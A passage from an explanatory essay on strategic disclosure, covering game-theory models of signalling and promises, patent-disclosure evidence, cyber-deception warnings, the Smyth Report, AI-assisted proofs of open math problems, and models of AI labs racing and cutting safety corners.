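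The rival may also spend its money on the wrong thing. The Soviets built the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile to stop high-flying American aircraft such as the XB-70 bomber, most of which never entered service. Neither was much use against the low-flying bombers that the United States deployed. Mahnken suggests that governments could cause such waste deliberately by revealing projects they know are dead ends, though he doesn't show that Washington planned the waste in this case.

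During missile defence tests in 1983 and 1984, the United States tried to deceive the Soviet Union. Officials planned to blow up the target if an interceptor came close, so that the Soviets would think it had hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for this to work. For the fourth test, officials removed the explosive but illuminated the target to make it easier to find, and the interceptor hit it. They later dropped the deception, partly because exposure would have damaged the Soviet belief in American technical superiority. The Soviet ambassador in Washington said that Soviet leaders took President Reagan's missile defence plans seriously, but this doesn't show that the test influenced them.

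Mahnken doubts that the approach would work as well against China. The Soviet economy was so much smaller than the American one that the United States could spend more than it forced Moscow to spend and still come out ahead. China can afford to respond, so a disclosure would have to cost China considerably more than it costs the United States.

### Persuading a rival not to compete

A disclosure of strength can instead persuade the rival to save its money. Paarporn and Brown (2022), in *Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games*, study two sides that divide their forces among several battlefields. Whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. If the battlefields are worth $\phi$ in total and the two sides have forces *A* and *B*, the first side's equilibrium winnings are

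$$\pi_A = \begin{cases} \phi\,\dfrac{A}{2B} & \text{if } A \le B \\[2ex] \phi\left(1 - \dfrac{B}{2A}\right) & \text{if } A > B \end{cases}$$

Only the first side knows how large its force is. It commits to a signal, and the rival then decides how much force to buy.

Suppose the battlefields are worth 100 in total. The discloser is equally likely to have 12 units or 5, and the rival pays 5 for each unit it buys. Against 12 units, each unit the rival buys wins it only 100/24, or about 4.2, so it would rather not compete. Against 5 units, its first unit wins 10. With no signal, the rival expects the discloser to have 8.5 units on average and buys about 9.

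| Signal | Discloser's expected payoff | Rival's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 8 |
| Always the truth | 68 | 15 |
| "Strong" whenever strong, and 40% of the time when weak | 81 | 9 |

The last rule is best for the discloser. As in the prosecutor's case, the discloser gives as many false positives as it can while the recipient still responds as the discloser wants. After hearing "strong", the rival expects an average of 10 units, and at that level each unit the rival buys would win exactly what it costs.

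The rival also does better with either signal than with none. The battle itself is zero-sum, but the rival's spending hurts the rival without directly helping the discloser, so both sides can benefit from avoiding that spending.

In this example, a signal helps only if the rival pays between about 4.2 and 5.9 per unit. At higher prices the rival stays out anyway, while at lower prices it competes even against a force it knows to be strong, and convincing it of that strength makes it buy more. Across all cases, the best signal can nearly double the discloser's payoff, which happens when the rival is almost sure that the discloser is strong but is still just willing to fight.

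Paarporn and Brown assume that the discloser chooses its rule before it knows its own strength, and that a strong discloser always sends the "strong" signal. They also assume that the rival learns only how large the force is, whereas the neighbour in the missile example might learn how to defeat it.

### Promising what you will do next

A player can also disclose its intentions. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (Artemov and Prud'homme, 2026) shows how truthful promises can steer a cautious opponent. In the paper's smallest example, player A goes left or right, and player B then chooses between two outcomes.

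| A's move | B's first option | B's second option |
|---|---|---|
| Left | A gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |
| Right | A gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 2 |

Whether A goes left or right, B prefers its second option. But A judges each move by its worst possible outcome, a rule called **maximin**, instead of trying to predict B's choice. A could get nothing by going left but would get at least 1 by going right, so it goes right. B then takes its second option, and A gets 3.

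Now B truthfully promises to take its second option if A goes left. Going left then guarantees A a payoff of 2, so A goes left. A's guaranteed payoff has risen from 1 to 2, but its actual payoff has fallen from 3 to 2, and B's has risen from 2 to 3.

B would have done what it promised anyway, because that was already its best choice. The promise misleads A only because B doesn't also disclose what it would do on the right. If B disclosed that too, A would see a guaranteed 3 there and go right. A could protect itself by asking what B would do on the right, or by working out what B would want to do there.

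The trick doesn't always work. If A's two payoffs on the left are swapped, the same promise rules out the 2 and leaves the 0. Going left still guarantees A only 0, so A goes right as before.

Even long games require few promises. Suppose A and B take turns, each moving *n* times with two options at every move. The game then lasts 2*n* moves and has $4^n$ possible endings. Artemov and Prud'homme call an ending inducible if A would follow the path to it once B had revealed all its moves along that path. They prove that B can bring about any inducible ending by promising at most *n* moves, because B moves only *n* times. If each player moves ten times, B needs at most ten promises, although the game has more than a million possible endings.

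B cannot induce every ending. In an example with two moves each, A's payoffs at the 16 endings rise from 0 to 15, left to right, and B can induce only the endings where A gets 10, 11, 14 or 15. Finding the best path may also be hard, since the number of paths grows exponentially even though the number of promises doesn't.

The result doesn't contradict the rule that telling the truth can't help against a pure opponent, because A ignores what it knows about B's interests and so isn't playing an equilibrium strategy. B must know A's payoffs and be sure that A reasons this way. Someone dealing with an unfamiliar opponent would rarely know that much.

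### How people respond to warnings

Researchers have tested some of these ideas in **security games**, where a defender has too few guards to protect every target. The defender can send warnings, including false ones, to deter attacks on unguarded targets.

Suppose a company monitors 40% of its computers, and an intruder gains 5 from attacking an unmonitored one and loses 5 from attacking a monitored one. The company shows a warning on every monitored computer and on two-thirds of the others. Half the computers with warnings are then monitored, so the intruder expects to gain nothing by attacking one. In theory, the intruder attacks only the 20% of computers without warnings.

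In *Towards Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models* (Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2019), people played attackers in an online game against a defence algorithm that used deceptive signals. They attacked far more often than the theory of perfectly rational play predicted.

One possible reason is that people choose the better option more often than the worse one, but not always. Economists call this quantal response. When two options are equally good, such a person picks each half the time. The company's warnings would then stop only half the attacks they were supposed to prevent. Showing fewer false warnings would make each warning more convincing, but it would also leave more computers with no warning.

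Attackers' past experience may also affect how they respond to warnings. *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, a later paper from the same research group, models attackers who decide by recalling how similar choices turned out. If such an attacker ignores a warning and gets away with it, they will take the next one less seriously. Since attackers have different experiences, a single rate of false warnings is unlikely to suit them all. *Adaptive Cyber Deception* (Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) therefore presents a scheme that adjusts its signals to each attacker.

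Disclosing that deception is possible can also help the defender. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (2021) describes experiments in which researchers told participants about decoy devices on a network. Deception made the participants slower to move and attack. A defender may therefore gain from admitting that some of its machines are fake, as long as it doesn't say which.

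Theorists have been slow to use these findings. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) notes that models of deception in systems that link computers to physical equipment still assume a perfectly rational attacker, although defenders of physical sites have used quantal response successfully. Real intruders have more to lose than laboratory volunteers, so they may be more careful.

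## How a disclosure speeds up the recipient's work

In the missile example, whether to show or hide the defence depended on how likely the neighbour was to find a countermeasure after seeing it. That likelihood depends on what the neighbour can learn from the disclosure.

Thomas Edison tried two thousand filament materials before he settled on one for his light bulb, according to a column published by CEPR, a network of economists. His patent gave later inventors **usable content**, because they could start from his filament. But a rival could have gained from much less than the patent. A list of the materials that failed would have **ruled out dead ends**. News that a good bulb existed would have **proved that one was possible**, and a rumour that Edison was working on filaments would have **drawn attention to a target**. Disclosed **pieces combine** with what the recipient already has,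 so a rival with an excellent vacuum pump might have needed only one more fact.

### A model of the search

Suppose an agent has ten approaches to a problem, and all look equally promising. Only one works, each takes a year to try, and the agent tries them one at a time. On average, it succeeds after 5.5 years.

Let each year cost 1 and let success be worth 10. An agent that knows one approach works expects a net gain of 10 − 5.5 = 4.5. An agent that isn't sure has to allow for trying all ten and finding nothing. If it gives a probability *p* to the claim that the problem can be solved at all, its expected net gain from a full search is

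$$10p - 5.5p - 10(1-p) = 14.5p - 10$$

This is positive only if *p* is above about 69%. An agent that puts *p* at 20% never starts. Trying one or two approaches and then giving up isn't worthwhile either, because the first attempt costs 1 and earns only 0.2 on average.

| What the agent learns | Expected time | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it puts the chance at 20%) | Never starts | 0 |
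| One of the ten approaches works | 5.5 years | 4.5 |
| One works, and five named ones don't | 3 years | 7 |
| Which one works | 1 year | 9 |

For a doubter, the largest change comes from the message with the least technical content.

Learning about dead ends helps an agent less if it doubts the whole idea. If the 20% agent learns only that five particular approaches fail, its estimate drops to 11%, because there are fewer ways left for the idea to work. But the list also shortens the remaining search, and for some agents this matters more. With five approaches left, searching is worthwhile for any agent whose initial estimate was above about 59%, so agents who began between 59% and 69% search only because of the disclosure.

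The value of a list also depends on what the agent has already tried. If it knows the problem is solvable and has worked through four of the five dead ends itself, it has six approaches left and expects to need another 3.5 years. The list then saves it half a year.

An agent with enough staff or computers could try all ten approaches at once and finish in a year. Ruling out five would save it money but no time. It would still need to know which problems deserve that much effort.

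When a recipient is developing the components of a project in parallel, disclosing one of them speeds up the project only if that component would have been finished last. Suppose a weapon needs three components, which a rival will finish in two, four and nine years. Giving the rival the nine-year component brings the weapon forward by five years, while giving it either of the others changes nothing. A discloser who doesn't know which component will take the rival longest can't tell whether disclosing one will speed up the weapon.

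Some recipients also learn more than others from proof that something is possible. Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025), in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, model a firm that announces a pending patent application without technical details. If the follower's own project closely resembles the leader's, the announcement makes the follower more optimistic and can lead it to start research. If the projects have little in common, the follower learns less about its own chances, and the threat of a patent may deter it. In their data on American firms, press releases about patent applications were more common in industries where rivals' products, and so presumably their research, were less alike.

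### Patents that inventors could read

An inventor gets a patent in exchange for publishing how the invention works. Some legal scholars doubt that anybody learns much from patents, because lawyers can draft them vaguely and inventors may avoid reading them for fear of being accused of wilful infringement.

Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, tested whether disclosure speeds up the recipient's work by studying the period before the internet, when the public could read the full collection of US patents only at the patent office's headquarters and in designated libraries. After a new patent library opened, local patenting rose by 8 to 20% relative to similar regions. In an earlier research brief with the same title, Furman and colleagues (2018) explain that the office added 59 libraries between 1975 and 1997, and that the control group was nearby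 libraries that held other government documents. Patent rights were the same in both places, so only access to the information differed.

Several details suggest that people were reading the patents. The effect faded beyond about 15 miles, roughly as far as visitors would travel. It was strongest in chemistry, where a formula is hard to disguise, and it was absent for libraries that opened after patents went online. Local inventors also began to draw on ideas from further away. But libraries applied to join, so some may have done so where patenting was about to rise anyway, though this would have required very good timing.

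A change in American law provides a much larger test. The patent office began publishing most applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed on November 29, 2000. Until then it had published them only when it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared each of 316,563 American applications filed between 1998 and 2003 with its European "twin", an application for the same invention in Europe, where the 18-month rule already applied. After the change, later patents cited the American twins 14.7% more often over ten years, and the delay before those citations fell by 25 to 29%. In the published version, Hegde and colleagues (2023) estimate that the law brought disclosure forward by about a year and a half.

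Because the European office was already publishing the same inventions, the comparison measures only the added effect of a second publication in America. Ending complete secrecy would probably have had a larger effect. In *Patents and knowledge diffusion*, Baruffaldi and Simeth compared patents from before and after the same law took effect and also found that citations rose. Citations are an imperfect measure, since an inventor can cite a patent that didn't speed up their work. Licensing dates are a closer measure, and *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* found that earlier publication cut the average delay before a licensing deal in the biomedical industry by about ten months.

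Hegde and colleagues also found that very similar patents overlapped less after the change, while patents in distant but related areas overlapped more. It seems that inventors who could see a competitor's application stopped duplicating it, and that others borrowed from it. Both would help an adversary. An adversary that avoids repeating the discloser's work can spend that effort on something else.

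### Cutting recipients off

During the Second World War, the American government ordered more than 11,000 patent applications kept secret. It lifted nearly all the orders together in November 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses this shared end date to compare inventions that stayed secret for years with those that stayed secret for only a few months.

Officials chose important inventions to keep secret, so secret patents were better than average. Gross therefore compared them with other patents of the same class and year, and measured how the gap changed with the filing date. Among firms that had no wartime research contract, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than secret patents filed in 1940. The difference appeared in inventions from three or four years afterwards and then faded. Long secrecy delayed later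 inventors, but they don't seem to have lost the ideas permanently. Gross found no such effect for the inventions of government research contractors, who could ask for permission to share them with military suppliers.

The orders kept technical information out of view. New technical terms from the titles of secret patents did not become noticeably more common in other patents and in books until 1945. Almost none of these terms appear in the chemical company DuPont's product catalogues of 1944 and 1946, compared with about a tenth of the new terms from ordinary patents. But the secrecy also hurt the government's own side. When a large share of a firm's applications in a field were ordered secret, the firm was more likely to stop patenting in that field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960.

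The First World War separated scientists more suddenly. Journals arrived late or not at all, conferences stopped, and after the war the Allies boycotted scientists from Germany and its partners. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, found that the share of citations going to recent research from the other camp fell by about 85%. Citations to the other camp's pre-war research didn't fall in the same way, so scientists probably hadn't seen the recent work, rather than choosing not to cite it.

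American biochemists had relied on leading research from the other camp, while American biologists had relied more on research from home. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. The war also disrupted much else, but Iaria and colleagues got similar results when they controlled for shocks to each field and each camp, and when they excluded chemists, who did the most weapons work.

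Scientists of above-average productivity lost 5 to 15 times as much output, in absolute terms, as the rest, apparently because they had more to combine with the missing research. If the same is true of adversaries, a published result helps the strongest one most, and a discloser who judges the harm by its effect on a typical reader will underestimate it.

### Disclosures that slow the recipient down

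In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration ended an exemption that had let makers of some medical devices keep reports of failures and injuries from the public, and it released 6 million of these reports. Kao and Cunningham (2026) found in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* that the rate of innovation in the affected markets then fell by 17%. Most of the fall came from firms reacting to what they learned about competitors' products, and the fall was smaller where a device had no close substitutes.

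The search model can produce this result if some approaches are more promising than others. Suppose a firm gives its favourite approach a 30% chance and each of nine others 2%. With the same costs and prize as before, the favourite is worth trying because it costs 1 and earns 3 on average, but the others aren't. If a competitor's injury reports show that the favourite fails, the firm drops the project.

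However, a firm can launch fewer products without progressing more slowly if the designs it skips would have failed. Kao and Cunningham found that the devices firms did introduce were more incremental, but also safer and of higher quality. An adversary that dropped its worst ideas in the same way might become more dangerous while appearing less active.

Some firms publish research to block a rival's patents. In *Strategic Scientific Disclosure*, Valentine, Zhang and Zheng (2025) studied a 2011 law that gave American patents to the first inventor to file instead of the first to invent. Firms that were slow to file in a technology began publishing more scientific papers about it, and the patent office then rejected more of their competitors' applications for lack of novelty or for obviousness. Competitors could still read the papers, but they could no longer patent the ideas in them. This works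 only against recipients that need a patent, so it wouldn't hinder a foreign army or a criminal gang.

### The Smyth Report

On August 12, 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, a long account of the atomic bomb project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Most people call it the Smyth Report. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted the public to have some basis for debating the weapon. He also wanted scientists to know what they could discuss and to keep quiet about the rest.

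The report explained the physics of fission, described the methods that had produced enriched uranium, and outlined how reactors made plutonium. It included very little about the design of the bombs and left out much of the engineering. Similarly, when the government lifted the wartime secrecy orders on patents that November, it kept the fission project's patents sealed, Gross notes.

By the time the report came out, everybody knew from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb worked, which was the most important fact. In the model, *p* was already 1 for every government. The report then shortened the list of approaches by showing which ways of making bomb material had succeeded on an industrial scale. A country starting from nothing could have used it to avoid years of work on the wrong methods.

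The Soviet Union published a Russian translation of the report in 1946 and tested its first bomb in August 1949, but the report probably contributed little to that. Soviet spies, among them the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had already supplied much more detailed information, including the design of the plutonium bomb. The report may still have helped because Soviet managers could give it to ordinary engineers, whereas they could show stolen documents to only a few trusted people. It would have been far more useful to a government without spies in the American project.

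### A rumour about a prize problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer as one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that such a flow could break down in this way.

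According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers heard a rumour on September 1 that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and they began testing a new internal model on all the open ones that day. About 100 copies of the model, working together as agents for 50 hours, solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The researchers then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. A group of roughly 10,000 agents found the answer on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents had started.

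The rumour was wrong. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, it concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had used AI models to solve a version of the Euler problem and had an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. An agent decides whether to search based on what it believes, so a false report that a problem has been solved can start a search just as well as a true one. The search then succeeds if the agent can solve the problem.

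The rumour contained no mathematics, and OpenAI's researchers didn't know whether flows stay smooth or can break down, so they asked different groups of agents to prove each possibility. Both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on a method that had been in print for years. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had shown how to stack infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down, but the force acting on their fluid wasn't smooth enough to satisfy the rules of the prize. Many people could have read their work, but few had both a model strong enough to complete it and a reason to start that week.

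Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a dispute over whether anything else passed between the teams. Buckmaster had put his drafts into Codex, an OpenAI tool. He says he asked whether the model had trained on those sessions and got no answer (statement quoted in Willison, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. It also says that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it can't rule this out. If the data did help, the case involves usable content as well as a rumour.

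It is hard to say how much time the rumour saved. The new model had been in training only since August 28, and OpenAI would surely have tried it on famous problems before long. The rumour may have brought the attempt forward by a few weeks at most. The researchers concentrated on Navier–Stokes because of their own Euler result, not because of the rumour.

News that a particular problem has been solved would be more useful to a team with a smaller budget. *Open No More* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, reports that OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems in mathematics in October, but that its AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. Someone using the same system and choosing at random from those problems would need more than ten attempts, on average, for each success. A reliable tip about which problem is solvable would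 save nearly all of the failed attempts.

Being told the answer to an open problem can also help the recipient with the proof. After an AI system solved a researcher's own open problem, the researcher found the proof unsatisfying and hard to read, but writes in *Even more on AI and math* that it did help "to know which way the problem would resolve".

### After the proof is public

Complete disclosure lets recipients do more than copy. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. It said that for a formula with *n* variables, every method needs time that grows at least as fast as $2^{cn}$ for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI's paper gives a method whose running time, apart from a much smaller factor, is

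$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*, so the hypothesis is false.

*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) records that two other researchers, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had posted their own proofs by October 28. They aimed for simplicity and didn't try to match the best running time. Bernardo Subercaseaux had already noticed a consequence for a different question, about simulating an idealised type of computer. A month later, Cook reported an even simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

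These proofs came quickly because their authors could work from the original. They also lowered the skill the next reader needs. For a theorem this is a pure gain, but the same process would apply to a dangerous method. A discloser who publishes something only a few experts can follow should expect, within days or weeks, a version that many more people can follow. Attackers do something similar when they study a published software flaw.

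### What the recipient would have found anyway

A disclosure speeds up the recipient's work only by how much sooner the recipient succeeds than they would have without it. A recipient who hears nothing may still solve the problem alone, steal the answer, or read it when somebody else publishes.

Suppose a rival working alone would need five years on average to find a method, with the same chance of success at every moment. Three other laboratories are equally good and would publish at once. If the four searches are independent, the average wait until the rival has the method is

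$$\frac{1}{\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{5}} = 1.25 \text{ years}$$

The discloser's silence therefore delays the recipient by 15 months, not five years. If the other three would also keep quiet, the delay would be the full five years, so it depends more on how many people would publish the secret than on how many could find it.

One disclosure can speed up some recipients much more than others, as OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows. Anthropic released its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), soon afterward. The paper reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, ten days before OpenAI published. If OpenAI had not published, Anthropic would have missed almost nothing. O'Donnell and Kintali would have been delayed, but only until Anthropic decided to publish.

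Real searches are rarely independent, since rivals read the same papers and acquire similar tools at about the same time. If four laboratories are waiting for a better generation of AI models, none may succeed for years, and then all four may succeed within a month. A valuable secret could become nearly worthless once the new models arrive. Discoveries that look independent may also result from a leak. Without OpenAI's own account of the rumour, the Navier–Stokes proof would have looked like a coincidence.

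Wartime officials could lift a secrecy order if the enemy already had comparable technology, but they seldom did so before 1945. Gross found early releases noted for only 311 of the 4,837 orders in one agency's records. An official at the time wrote of a "natural tendency" to play it safe. An official may be blamed for releasing a secret too early, but nobody is likely to notice the inventions that a needless order prevented.

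Finders can keep a discovery secret for longer if they all stay silent. When Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in deployed cryptography, either company could have made the other's caution pointless by publishing. Both restricted access, so each company's silence is more effective than it would have been alone, at least until a third team finds the same weaknesses.

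## Telling a rival how far you have got

News that one firm is ahead can make its rival give up or try harder, depending on whether the rival thinks it can still catch up. Suppose two firms are racing, and the first to finish wins a prize worth 100. The rival can quit, spend 20 to carry on at its normal pace, or spend 45 to sprint.

| Leader's lead | Rival's chance at normal pace | Rival's chance if it sprints | Rival's best choice |
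|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 70% | Normal pace, for an expected gain of 30 |
| Small | 20% | 60% | Sprint, for an expected gain of 15 |
| Large | 5% | 20% | Quit |

If the rival assumes the two firms are level, a leader should prove a large lead and hide a small one. But if leaders always announce large leads, a rival that hears nothing will conclude that the lead is small or doesn't exist. Silence then prevents a sprint only if the rival thinks the chance of a small lead is below one in four.

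A drug company's reaction to a competitor's disclosure seems to depend on how strong the competitor is. Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, used project-level data on clinical trials, which companies register online. Firms invested less in research after a strong competitor disclosed that it was starting a trial, and more after a weak competitor did. Strong competitors deterred others more in areas of medicine where trials often succeed. A weak competitor's trial may simply suggest that an idea is promising, so firms that invest more aren't necessarily trying to catch up.

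### When to publish an interim result

In January 2003 Boeing named a planned airliner the 7E7, saying the name "signals the company's commitment" to developing it. Five months later it announced it would build the wing and fuselage from composite materials. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, suggests that Boeing may have been trying to discourage competitors, even though such details could also help them.

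In Gill's model, two firms each get an interim result between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A better result leads on average to a better product. The leader gets its result first and decides whether to pay for development. It can also publish the result, at a small cost. The follower then gets its own result and, if the leader has published a better one, can use it to close part of the gap. Publishing also shows that the leader is carrying on, because a firm that was giving up wouldn't pay to publish.

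Let *a* be the leader's result and *s* the share of the gap that the follower can close. Let *b* be the lowest result with which the follower would carry on after hearing nothing, and $\bar b$ the lowest with which it would carry on if it knew the leader was doing so. The second is higher because the follower would have to share the market. A leader that is carrying on should publish if

$$b + s(a-b) < \bar b$$

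The left side is what a borderline follower would have after learning from the leader. If that still isn't enough to justify carrying on, publishing drives out more followers than it helps.

Suppose development costs 0.6 and each firm earns 20% less if both bring out a product. Then $\bar b$ is 0.5. If the follower can close three-quarters of the gap, *b* is about 0.36, and the leader's best plan is as follows:

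| Leader's result | Plan |
|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Give up and publish nothing |
| 0.33 to 0.55 | Publish and carry on |
| Above 0.55 | Carry on in secret |

A leader keeps its best results secret because publishing them would help the follower too much, so a follower that hears nothing can't tell whether the leader has failed or is doing very well. If the follower could close only a quarter of the gap, the leader would publish every result worth developing.

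Whether the leader discloses also depends on the cost of development. If it is low enough, the follower will stay in the race whatever the leader reveals, so the leader keeps quiet. With a moderate cost and fierce competition, the follower already assumes that a silent leader is carrying on, and publishing can only help the follower. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) similarly finds that a firm gains from revealing a breakthrough only if research is costly and its rival hasn't revealed one. According to *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025), very large rewards for winning can also discourage disclosure.

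A firm may do best to be open early and secretive later. Gans (2026), in *Competitive Exposure and Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, describes a startup whose first successful public test attracts customers and investors without provoking a competitor. A second public success would persuade the competitor to enter the market, so the startup runs its next test quietly.

### Cutting corners in a close race

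A rival can also try to catch up by taking less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build a very powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance that it avoids a disaster. **Enmity** measures how much a team minds another team's success, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster).

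Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | *μ* | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when that capability is low, but it then wins only if the other team is even weaker. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the other team is close behind. At enmity 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

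The last row shows that openness can also reduce the danger. When *μ* is small, capability matters less relative to cutting corners, so a team that doesn't know its rival's capability takes large risks. At enmity 0.5, a team that knows it is at least 0.5 ahead can choose full safety.

Armstrong and colleagues thought AI teams in 2013 were close to total ignorance, because nobody knew which approach would work. Laboratories now know much more about their own models, so the practical choice is between the last two columns.

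In this model, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, make the winner partly a matter of luck. If two states have performance levels $k_1$ and $k_2$, meaning capability minus safety, the first wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{m k_1}}{e^{m k_1} + e^{m k_2}}$$

The **decisiveness** *m* determines how much a lead raises the chance of winning. A side with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 98% of the time if *m* is 20. When *m* is low, a small lead matters little, so neither side gains much by cutting corners, even in a close race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. In their illustration, public information becomes more dangerous at *m* = 6, where a side with a lead of 0.2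 wins 77% of the time.

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which showed the United States that it was behind but could catch up. President Eisenhower had given the American programme low priority, but after Sputnik the United States sped it up and launched its own satellite less than four months later. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme, and its rivals didn't start a race.

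The outcome was different when the Soviet Union exaggerated its lead in long-range missiles. The premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about mass production, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Americans might have held back if Soviet leaders had backed up their claims, but the Soviets had too few missiles to do so. These cases illustrate the model but don't really test it, and nobody can measure decisiveness directly.

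*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some support to the idea that close competition encourages risk-taking. In the experiment, 338 people played a racing game in pairs. Each round, a player moved 1 step by choosing safe development or 1.5 steps by choosing unsafe development, which paid more but added to the risk of a setback at the end. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option, although the researchers had predicted it would.

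People were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it more often when they were behind in the race and less often when they were ahead, though the evidence for this is weaker and depends on how the researchers analysed the data. The researchers hadn't planned either analysis in advance. The experiment also can't show whether hiding positions would have made players more careful, because it didn't compare hidden positions with visible ones.

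### When a safety warning reveals progress

A laboratory that discovers a dangerous ability in its AI model may want to warn the people who can defend against it. But more advanced models are more likely to have such abilities, so the warning also gives competitors evidence that the laboratory is ahead. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies a warning that proves the danger but contains no technical help or performance figures.

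Laboratory A looks for dangers in its project, and laboratory B decides whether to start its next research push early. In Ding's numerical example, A finds proof of a danger 20% of the time. The chance that A has reached an important milestone is 70% when it finds proof and 10% when it doesn't. A's lead isn't secure, so B has more to gain from hurrying if A has reached the milestone.

After a warning, hurrying gains B 4 if A is advanced and costs it 6 if not:

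| | A is advanced | A is not advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial gain | 10 | 0 |
| Cost of hurrying | −3 | −3 |
| Extra accident cost, now that the danger is confirmed | −3 | −3 |
| Total | 4 | −6 |

B therefore hurries if it thinks the chance that A is advanced is above the pursuit threshold *u*. If $v_H$ and $v_L$ are the commercial gains in the two columns, *c* is the cost of hurrying and *h* is the extra accident cost, then

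$$u = \frac{c + h - v_L}{v_H - v_L} = \frac{3 + 3 - 0}{10 - 0} = 60\%$$

With no news at all, B would expect to lose 1.4 by hurrying, so it keeps to its planned pace.

A gains *b* from giving a warning, including any reward and the benefit of better defences. Preparing the warning, which involves work such as checking the evidence and removing sensitive details, reduces A's payoff by between 0 and 12, with all values equally likely. If B hurries, A loses 3 when A is advanced and 1 when it isn't. Advanced laboratories therefore have more reason to stay silent, even when they hold the same evidence of danger as others.

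Suppose *b* is 4. If B never reacted, both kinds of laboratory would give a warning whenever it cost less than 4, and 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, so B would want to hurry every time. But if B always hurried, advanced laboratories would give a warning only if it cost less than 1, and the others only if it cost less than 3. Only 44% of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, so B would stop reacting.

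In equilibrium, B hurries after 60.61% of warnings. Advanced laboratories give a warning if it costs less than 2.18, and the others if it costs less than 3.39. Exactly 60% of warnings then come from advanced laboratories, so B is indifferent between hurrying and waiting. B doesn't have to choose at random, because Ding gets similar results if there are many possible rivals with different costs, some of whom hurry while others wait.

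In the example, defenders who hear a warning cut the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, while a rival that hurries raises it by 4. Warnings therefore reduce the risk as long as they prompt the rival to hurry in fewer than 75% of cases.

| Return to reporting | Advanced laboratories with evidence that give a warning | Others with evidence that give a warning | Chance that a warning triggers pursuit | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
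|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no subsidy) | 3.41% | 5.30% | 11.36% | −0.0202 |
| 2.475 | 11.25% | 17.50% | 37.50% | −0.0394 |
| 4 | 18.18% | 28.28% | 60.61% | −0.0244 |
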